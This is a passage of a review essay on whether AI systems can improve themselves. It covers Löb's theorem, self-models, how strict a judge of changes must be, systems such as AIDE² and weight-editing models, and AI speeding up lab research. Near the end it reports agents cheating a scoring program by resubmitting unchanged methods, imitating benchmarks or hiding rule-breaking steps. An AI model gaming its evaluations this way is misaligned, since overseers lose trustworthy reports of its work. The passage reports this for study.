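Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies the same division of labour to systems that developers can build now. A proposer, such as a language model, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it, and a small trusted program called a gate checks the evidence. In one example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The gate accepts a change that makes a number at the start of a list multiply the rest, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because a proof shows that existing programs will work as before. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.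 The proposer does not have to be trustworthy or know its own limits. But the gate enforces only its rule, which here protects existing programs and does not require the change to be useful.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A system that rewrites itself leaves its future decisions to the new version. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that such a system would benefit from assurance that whatever it proves after the change will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how much of this assurance a formal reasoner can have.

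Let $T$ be a formal theory that includes arithmetic and can describe its own proofs. Write $T \vdash P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", and $\Box P$ for the same claim expressed inside the theory. Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" only if it can also prove $P$ itself. The proof uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$, which is equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$":

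1. If $\psi$ is provable, then so is "if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$", because the two are equivalent.
2. If $\psi$ is provable, then $T$ can also prove that it is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
3. Together, these steps show that if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$ is provable.
4. By assumption, $T$ proves that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. So if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$ is true.
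5. Step 4 is exactly what $\psi$ states, so $T$ has now proved $\psi$.
6. Since $\psi$ is provable, $P$ follows from step 4.

A theory that could prove its own reliability for every statement would prove every statement, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way when they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

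Suppose agent A takes only actions that $T$ proves safe, and is designing a successor, B, that follows the same rule. B will face situations that A cannot foresee. A can establish that B will act only when $T$ proves the action safe, but A must also establish that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, A can do this only for actions it can already prove safe.

According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that such an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. Each generation could therefore prove less than the one before. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

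The theorem rules out one kind of blanket guarantee. It does not show that B is unsafe or less capable than A, and A can still check B's proofs one at a time, as Amin's gate does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also mentions two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can use a proof to justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

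Löb's theorem also does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, a point that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent can be 99% confident in its successor without a proof that the successor is always right. The paper sketches theorems in which an agent that maximises its expected utility has no reason to modify its own later choices.

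These theorems need strong assumptions, for example that the environment rewards what an agent does and not how it thinks. Demski and colleagues complain that in one version the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it believes its own decisions are good. The theorems also address whether an agent would want to change its behaviour, not whether a new version would be more capable.

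Löb's theorem matters to someone who wants a proof that every future decision will be sound. Developers who accept a change because it does well in tests do not rely on the guarantee that the theorem rules out. The theorem also does not limit how accurately a system can estimate its success rate from past results.

### Incomplete but useful self-models

No accurate system can answer every question about itself. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that judges whether computer programs always finish running. The system may answer "don't know", but it is never wrong. They then construct a program that depends on the system's own judgements.

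G takes two inputs, another program and a record of the system judging that program. If the record ends with the judgement that the other program always finishes, G runs that program on the same two inputs and returns something different from its output. Otherwise, G stops at once.

G always finishes, because it runs another program only when the system, which is never wrong, has judged that the program will finish. But the system can never judge that G always finishes. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself and the record of that judgement, and G's output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. The system must therefore answer "don't know" about G, even though people who trust the system can prove in a few lines that G always finishes. Extending the system to cover G does not help, since the same method produces a new program that the extended system cannot judge.

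Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for calibration. If a system always finishes running and its probabilities are never more than 25 percentage points from the truth, it must decline to judge some program that finishes at least 99% of the time.

An accurate system therefore cannot have a complete self-model, but it often doesn't need the missing answers. Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. A coding agent's self-model is useful if it includes the fact that the agent fails four in ten repairs, mostly those involving several files, even if the agent cannot answer a question about G.

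A useful self-model need not predict the system's exact actions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its makers could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched for them and had good reason to believe it would play to win. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can expect its next thoughts to help without knowing what they will be.

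### Control over the learning process

Liu and van der Schaar give a more practical reason for self-knowledge. They argue that an agent can keep improving only if it can manage its own learning, and they divide this ability into three components. Metacognitive knowledge is the agent's assessment of its abilities, its tasks and the available ways of learning. Metacognitive planning is deciding what to learn next and how. Metacognitive evaluation is reviewing how the learning went to learn better next time. A student does all three if she notices that geometry is her weakest subject, decides to work through old exam papers, and finds a tutor when her marks do not improve.

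Liu and van der Schaar call these processes intrinsic when the agent carries them out and can adapt them, and extrinsic when people fix them in advance. Most existing self-improving agents rely on extrinsic processes. In STaR, for example, a language model writes out solutions to problems and trains on those that reach the known correct answer. The model improves, but people chose the problems, the training method and the test of success. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, has more control because it proposes its own next task, but its designers fixed the procedure for doing so.

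Fixed loops can fail when the tasks change or when the agent masters them. STaR cannot easily move from arithmetic to essays, because essays have no answer key. A model that already solves every problem in STaR's set also has little left to learn from it. If only people can redesign the loop, the pace of improvement depends on their time and skill.

This is a good argument that open-ended improvement requires a system to revise its methods, but a weaker one that it requires introspection, because an agent can control its own learning using outside information, for instance by choosing what to practise from its test results. Liu and van der Schaar consider sharing control between people and agents, and they acknowledge that people make mistakes in assessing themselves. Their argument also concerns sustained improvement across many fields, so a fixed loop could still produce large gains in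 one.

### Improvement without a self-model

Evolution produced the human brain without a model of what any organism could do. Organisms varied at random, and the variants that reproduced more became more common. Similarly, an automated search program can try thousands of settings and keep the best. Both are counterexamples to premise 2, that finding an improvement requires knowing where and why one fails.

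A defender of the premise can reply that blind search is slow. Yudkowsky describes evolution as design and testing with zero intelligence, and notes that it struggles to find two changes that help together but do harm separately. Suppose an agent's code allows 1,000 small edits, and an improvement needs a particular pair of them. Testing all 499,500 possible pairs at an hour each would take one machine 57 years. An engineer who understood why the two edits work together might need only one test.

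But the engineer's advantage comes from understanding the design, not from knowing the system's limits. A language model trained on a lot of text about programming can also propose much better edits than random ones.

Evolution is weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky calls it only weakly self-improving, because the process of selection stays roughly the same. Automated improvement can also stop. Yampolskiy imagines a program that speeds up other programs and is run on itself. It might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and soon not improve at all.

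Measured records are a better substitute for introspection than blind search, because they show where a system fails. But they cover only what someone has tested, and they can go out of date when the system changes. A defender of the argument might also object that such a record is a self-model. That is reasonable if "the system" includes its files, but then premise 5 is false of any current agent that has a record of its results. If a self-model has to be inside the network's weights, premise 4 is false, because the agent can learn about its failures from the file. The argument works only if "model" means the same thing in both premises, and neither meaning makes both true.

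Human researchers are another counterexample. They have improved AI systems for decades despite misjudging their own abilities, as people often do. However, their colleagues criticise their ideas, and other laboratories repeat their experiments. The comparison is therefore weaker for a system that marks all its own work, but a system with access to similar checks could benefit from them too, because improvement depends on whether the whole process catches mistakes.

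### How strict a judge needs to be

If most proposed changes are bad, even a judge that looks fairly accurate can accept more bad changes than good ones. Suppose 10% of proposed changes help, and a judge accepts 90% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 270 of the 900 bad ones, so only 25% of the accepted changes are good. If the judge still accepts 90% of the good changes but only 1% of the bad ones, it accepts 9 bad changes, and about 91% of the accepted changes are good.

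In general, if a share $b$ of proposals are good, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the good ones and $f$ of the bad ones, the share of accepted changes that are good is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + f(1-b)}.$$

| Good proposals | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 30% | 27% |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
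| 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% |

A self-improving system gains a lot by rejecting more bad changes but very little by accepting every good one. Better self-knowledge could raise the share of good proposals, but that share would have to rise from 10% to 77% to match the effect of a stricter judge.

Whether the system improves overall also depends on the size of the changes. With the lenient judge, there are three bad changes for every good one, so the average good change must gain more than three times what the average bad one loses. With the strict judge, it needs to gain only a tenth of what a bad one loses. Many bad changes may do nothing, in which case the system would improve even with the lenient judge, though it would accumulate useless code.

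Self-knowledge is still valuable because it reduces the number of tests needed. With the strict judge, a system must test about 11 proposals for each good change it adopts when 10% of proposals are good, but only about two when half are. If each test takes a week of computing, that difference could determine whether the process is worth running.

A system could judge its own changes if it made few enough mistakes in judging them. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* proves that checking one's own reasoning guarantees an improvement if the checking errors stay within certain bounds. The coding agents described earlier would make poor judges by this standard. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, 62% of the agents' estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher. If one in ten of a system's proposed changes to itself were good, and it accepted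 all of those and 62% of the bad ones, only about 15% of the accepted changes would be good.

Repeating the judgement helps only if the errors are independent. Four independent checks by the lenient judge would raise the share of good changes from 25% to 90%, but about a third of the good changes would fail at least one check. Asking the same model four times would help much less if it made the same mistake each time.

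The judge also has to measure the right thing. Yampolskiy notes that a general-purpose system may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether it has improved overall. For recursive self-improvement, a change must also help the system make further improvements. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. A judge that always reads the score correctly could therefore still choose the wrong version.

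### The requirement that survives

Self-improvement requires a check on proposed changes, and how strict the check must be depends on the proposals. When good changes are rare and bad ones do harm, it must reject nearly all the bad ones. The check can be a test suite, a proof checker or a person's review, and it can work without information about the system's limits. Premise 3 holds if it is read this way, but the required knowledge need not come from an internal self-model.

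Self-knowledge becomes more important as people do less of the work. Someone has to decide what to test, notice when a test no longer measures what matters, and look for weaknesses that the existing tests miss. A system that did all this without people would need some information about its competence on tasks it had not yet tried. That information could be rough, and the system could keep it in a file and correct it as results came in. An agent that only repairs programs doesn't need this information as long as its test suite remains a good guide to the repairs people want.

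## How do existing self-improving systems judge their own changes?

Most working self-improving systems test a change and keep it only if an outside check, such as a test suite or an answer key, shows a gain, rather than relying on their own opinion of it. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the available checks from most to least reliable: formal verifiers such as proof checkers, running the code, learned judges (models that grade work), and the model's own confidence. They observe that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement use checks near the top of this ranking.

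They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. One reason for caution is that the kind of check available depends on the task. Proof checkers and test suites exist mainly for mathematics and programming, where experiments are also cheap and quick, so researchers may find larger gains there partly because they can try more things. The more reliable checks also cover fewer tasks, while the least reliable, a model's stated confidence, can be applied to anything.

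### Proof checkers

Some systems improve a model through self-play, using a proof checker, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. One part generates mathematical statements, another tries to prove them, and only proofs that pass the checker count as successes. Chen and colleagues note that such a system can continue indefinitely without accepting a false improvement.

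That guarantee covers each proof, not the model that wrote it. Training on a thousand correct proofs may make a model better at proving things, or it may teach the model to prove only easy statements. The checker cannot show which has happened, so the model has to be tested on new problems. Amin's gate, described earlier, does use a proof to check a change to the system itself, but that proof only shows that existing behaviour is preserved.

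### Running the code

The Darwin Gödel Machine judges rewrites of its own code by their scores on programming benchmarks, instead of requiring a proof as Schmidhuber's machine did. It keeps an archive of the resulting versions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve changes algorithms instead of its own code. A language model proposes new versions of a program, and an automatic evaluator scores them. AlphaEvolve found faster code for multiplying matrices, better scheduling for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development. However, faster hardware and software do not by themselves make the next search better at finding algorithms.

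The most detailed evidence comes from AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe how one research agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another. The agent under revision gets a fixed budget for each of $T$ tasks, which include training models and designing algorithms. It sees a public score $r^{\mathrm{pub}}_t$ as it works on task $t$, then hands in one solution, $\hat{x}_t$. The system grades that solution on data the agent has never seen, which gives a private score $r^{\mathrm{priv}}_t$. The agent's overall grade is

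$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{\mathrm{priv}}_t(\hat{x}_t).$$

A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it gets a higher grade. The language model inside the agent stays the same, so any real gain has to come from the code around it.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other runs kept two and four rewrites. One change made the final agent divide its effort among several strategies instead of always refining its best solution so far. Another replaced the full history of earlier attempts with a short summary, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

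About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private grade had beaten the current agent on the public score. A system that relied on the public score would have kept them.

The gains also carried over to four outside benchmarks, where the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent. The largest gain was in weather forecasting, which none of the selection tasks involved. The final agent scored 0.79, compared with 0.26 for the starting agent and 0.40 for the engineers' agent. An earlier version, from step 47, did slightly better than the final one on two of the four, so a higher grade did not always mean better performance on outside benchmarks.

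A test can also stop tracking what people care about, and a system working alone would have to detect this itself. Chen and colleagues describe how A-Evolve-Training ran the whole post-training process of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human help. Partway through, its internal test scores reached record highs while its results on an outside measure stayed flat, and the system began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against the best human entry's 0.87. People had still chosen its objective, and it could detect the problem only because it had an outside measure.

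### Models that edit their own weights

In two studies from November 2026, a model wrote programs that changed its own weights directly, without the usual training. Its accuracy on mathematics problems with known answers showed whether the changes helped.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. They gave it access to its weights, a report of its results on 256 practice problems, and 20 chances to run itself. It could use these runs to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

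Several of its edits altered how strongly a layer writes along one direction in the model's internal activity. Let $W$ be a matrix through which a layer writes its output, and $u$ a direction of length one. Then

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W$$

removes a share $\alpha$ of the output along $u$ and leaves the rest alone. In one session, the model chose the direction that separated its unfinished answers from its finished ones, and removed 5% of it from two matrices in layer 8.

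In a later version of the experiment, the researchers' software also tested each finished edit on 256 problems hidden from the model. The model received the result and then chose whether to submit the edit. In three of the first eight sessions, the model had already dropped every edit based on its own tests. The results of the other five sessions are below, with gains in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Gain in the outside check | Model's choice | Gain on 490 new problems |
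|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting in 7 layers | 2.5 | submit | 0.5 |
| 2 | Changed one direction in the last layer | 6.6 | submit | 4.0 |
| 5 | Changed a decay setting in 1 layer | 0.2 | withdraw | not tested |
| 6 | Changed a decay setting in 9 layers | 0.2 | withdraw | not tested |
| 8 | Raised the timing setting in 48 layers | 2.5 | submit | 6.6 |

The unedited model solved 57.2% of the new problems, and session 8's edit raised this to 63.8%. The gains from sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be chance, but session 1's could be. The model's choices were sensible, but a rule that accepted any gain above one point would have made the same five, so the outside check explains the good choices at that stage.

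Without that check, smaller models of the same family did badly. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal whether an edit made it fail problems it had been solving. It then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4-billion-parameter model's own tests showed that its edits left it unable to solve anything, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. A reliable test is not enough if the system that reads the results also makes the decision and ignores them.

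In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) used a hidden test set, rather than the model's own judgment, to choose among the model's edits. In each generation of their SelfWrite loop, Qwen3.8-27B studies its own answers to 500 fresh problems, then writes eight edits, each in a separate session. The loop tests these edits on 500 hidden problems and merges the best one into the weights if it shows any gain. The edited model then writes the next round of edits.

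Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On 500 test problems not used to choose edits, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. A smaller gain on the test problems is to be expected, because repeatedly choosing the best of eight edits on the same hidden problems favours lucky edits. With four answers to each problem, the test gain is 29 more right answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no confidence interval for this gain, so its size is uncertain.

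### Learned judges and the model's own confidence

Many tasks have no test suite or answer key, so some systems use a language model as the judge. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the same model writes answers, grades them and trains on the grades. According to Chen and colleagues, model judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour longer answers and their own, and the order of the options affects their verdicts. Even with 80% agreement, such a judge could, like the lenient judge described earlier, accept more bad changes than good ones when good ones are rare. A system can also learn to raise its score on any measure without doing the task better, which is one reason to hide from it the problems used to judge its changes.

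Models' unaided judgements of their own work are weaker still. Chen and colleagues cite the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round led them to add more new information again.

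There are exceptions in both directions. In Self-Verified Distillation, a model reviewed its own solutions, trained on those that passed, and improved at mathematics, science and programming without an answer key. This makes sense if the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, as many models can, because the review then raises the share of right answers in the training data. But Chen and colleagues also describe training runs for programming in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, even though the reward came from real test results, which are a reliable check.

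### How a system that grades itself confirms its errors

When the same model produces and grades the answers, it tends to make the same mistakes in both roles. Chen and colleagues call the result a self-confirming loop. Rewards tied to confidence go disproportionately to the mistakes a model is most sure of.

Suppose a model has no answer key and uses its most common answer to each question as the key. On one question, it gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time.

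1. The model answers the question many times. The wrong answer is the most common, so it becomes the key.
2. Training rewards answers that match the key. Suppose each round halves the frequency of all other answers. The right answer falls from 40% to 20%, and the wrong one rises to 80%.
3. The model answers again and finds that 80% of its answers match the key. By its own measure it has improved.
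4. After two more rounds, 95% of its answers match the key and only 5% are right.

If the right answer had started at 60%, the same procedure would have raised it to 95%. The overall result therefore depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. Suppose every question starts with a 60–40 split between two answers, and the most common answer is right for 70 of 100 questions in one set but only 40 of 100 in a harder set.

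| Rounds of training | Model's score by its own key | Accuracy, easier set | Accuracy, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 44% |
| 2 | 90% | 66% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 41% |

The model improves on the easier set, though it can never get past 70%, and gets worse on the harder one. Its own score is the same in both cases, so that score can't be used to tell improvement from decline.

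This matters for systems that write their own problems. R-Zero starts from a single model and develops two roles, a Challenger and a Solver, using no problems supplied by people. The Challenger learns to pose problems at the edge of what the Solver can do, and the two improve together. If any system of this kind treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, that answer is likely to be wrong more often as the problems get harder. A program that can check the answers removes this difficulty, and Chen and colleagues report that self-play works remarkably well where one exists.

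Some outside information may be enough to keep such a loop from degrading. A few correct answers from people would expose the errors on those questions and give a rough estimate of the error rate on other questions. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has established how much a system needs.

### What checking costs

Most of the cost of these systems comes from checking changes. Srikanth and colleagues found that evaluating a rewrite cost much more than proposing it, so they could afford to use Claude Opus 4.7 to propose the rewrites, while the agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Zhang and Li likewise say that answering the fresh problems and grading the eight edits account for most of the cost of a generation.

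Neither study gives a percentage, but SelfWrite's settings allow a rough estimate. In each generation, the model writes 2,000 answers to the fresh problems to study itself. Checking takes another 18,000 answers, with 2,000 to grade the current model and 16,000 to grade eight edits. The eight editing sessions produce at most 1.28 million tokens in total. If answers average at least 1,000 tokens, which is likely for a model that reasons at length, checking accounts for about 85–90% of the text the model generates. This estimate excludes the computing time for inspecting weights and a final test that only the researchers see.

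The computation needed to test changes also limits what a system can learn about itself. In an early session, Fan and colleagues let the 27-billion-parameter model write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. It ran out of time after seven of its 20 runs and withdrew its edit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it used all 20 runs and found an edit that raised its accuracy on new problems by 1.1 points. In the later sessions, confirming an edit took 3,920 answers from the edited model, more than the 2,560 the model could request in a whole session.

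### Whether improved versions improve faster

None of these systems has been shown to improve faster because of its earlier improvements. AIDE² came closest to a proper test. In its main run, the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite of the agent being improved. Srikanth and colleagues then had the improved agent from step 47 propose the rewrites and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code.

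The improved agent and the engineers' agent ended with almost the same average grade, 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got near its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent. That could be the beginning of an acceleration, but results varied too much between runs to tell from three runs of each agent. The researchers call the test inconclusive and say that a decisive one would be prohibitively expensive.

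In SelfWrite, each edited model writes the next edit. The gains on the hidden problems were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points in the first four generations, and no edit helped in the fifth, so there is no sign of acceleration. The edited models may have been worse at writing edits, or later gains may have been harder to find. To tell which, the original model would have to write edits for the later versions as well.

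Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as rising without any declines over eight sessions, but each session restarted from the original model, so none of the three submitted edits built on another. Three unrelated results have a one in six chance of falling in rising order.

| System | What changes | What decides | Gain | Faster improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | Programming benchmarks | Better programming agents | Benchmark scores are a poor guide |
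| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms | Automatic evaluator | Faster code, better scheduling, simpler circuits | Not shown |
| AIDE² | Agent's code | Hidden grade | 0.703 to 0.778 | Inconclusive |
| Fan and colleagues' model | Weights | The model, after its own tests and an outside check | Up to 6.6 points | Not tested |
| SelfWrite | Weights | Hidden problems | 1.45 points on the test set | No sign of it |

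*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider field. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

### Choosing changes from measured weaknesses

Some systems choose their changes using measurements of their own weaknesses, although no study reviewed here has compared the same system with and without such measurements. Fan and colleagues' model started from a report on its own performance. In one session, the report showed that 80.5% of the model's answers had run out of space before finishing, while 96% of the finished ones were right. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop in time, and it looked for edits that would help it finish.

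The gains came in the area the report had identified as weak. On the new problems, the share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1% with session 8's edit, slightly more than the 6.6-point rise in accuracy. The smaller models received the same kind of report about the same weakness but either made no edit or broke themselves, so a diagnosis is not enough without the skill to act on it.

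The model got this picture from data rather than introspection. The researchers' software ran the practice problems and counted the failures, and the model examined its own internal activity as data. In SelfWrite, the model likewise compares data on its activity from problems it solved and problems it failed. AIDE² works from the grades and records of earlier versions. Its final agent also keeps a simple record of its own failures, and when at least 15% of its attempts contain bugs, it adds the most common recent error messages to its instructions. Srikanth and colleagues could not determine which of the agent's features produced its gains. Yang's proposed agent would go further and consult an explicit model of its abilities before every action, but it has not been built.

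The best evidence that an accurate diagnosis helps comes from a repair experiment. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, using random numbers, and the copy could then solve none of the test problems. They asked the undamaged model to repair the copy and told it only that some values were corrupted. The model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each of many matrices. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others.

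The model identified the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread and capped values in 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%.

This fault was planted in a known kind of place, and simple statistics could find it. A weakness such as poor planning on long tasks may have no single location in the weights, so a model that detected it might still be unable to identify what to change.

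## Does poor self-assessment keep AI research from being fully automated?

In AI laboratories, the largest self-improvement loop now running, models do much of the work of building their successors and people do the rest. Poor self-assessment probably accounts for some of the human work, because someone has to check what an agent cannot reliably check itself. But the evidence does not show that it is the main obstacle to full automation. Models also have weak research judgement, experiments need scarce computing power, and people can review only so much.

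### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that eight times as much code of equal quality would still imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

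Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, but it counted a session as a success only if the user had not needed to correct the agent, so it had some evidence beyond the agent's own account.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

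OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, as of July, none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

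The best outside evidence on whether this help speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

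That estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

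Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same Anthropic report.

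Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Their growth rates, $g_c$ for compute and $g_s$ for software, therefore add up to overall progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total means multiplying software progress by

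$$x = \frac{2(g_s + g_c) - g_c}{g_s} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_s}.$$

If software had been growing one to two times as fast as compute, $x$ would be between 2.5 and 3, which is Cotra's estimate. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Software progress needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute}}$, so doubling it through labour alone takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the current figure at roughly 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

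The agreement between those two numbers is weaker support than it seems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about model use and judged the results to be little evidence, partly because METR's own past research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also expected that staff who reported a fourfold gain in March had overestimated it. So the research has sped up even though the people who build these systems also misjudge their own performance.

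Still, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Full automation would require such contributions, and whether poor self-assessment prevents them depends on the kind of research.

### Research with a score to aim at

Agents do very well when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

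In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a less mechanical job. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty, which means answering confidently instead of signalling what the model does not know.

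For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote up a training method and submitted its code to a monitor. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, this program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\mathrm{closed} = \frac{\mathrm{score} - \mathrm{baseline}}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}}.$$

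The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. Closing half the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 0.5, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives 0.3. The program also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. Variety in the tests mattered because agents that worked towards a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

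Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the behaviours, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, so experienced researchers who could not run experiments were often wrong about what would work.

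A scoring program evaluated the agents' methods, so the agents did not have to judge how good the methods were. A file recorded what they had tried. In the same way, the agents could reduce another model's tendency to conceal uncertainty without being well calibrated themselves.

The scoring program had to be hard to cheat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation raised its score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmarks, or hid a step that broke the rules. An agent that cheats this way may know that its method is no better, so improving its self-knowledge would not stop the cheating.

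### Research without a score

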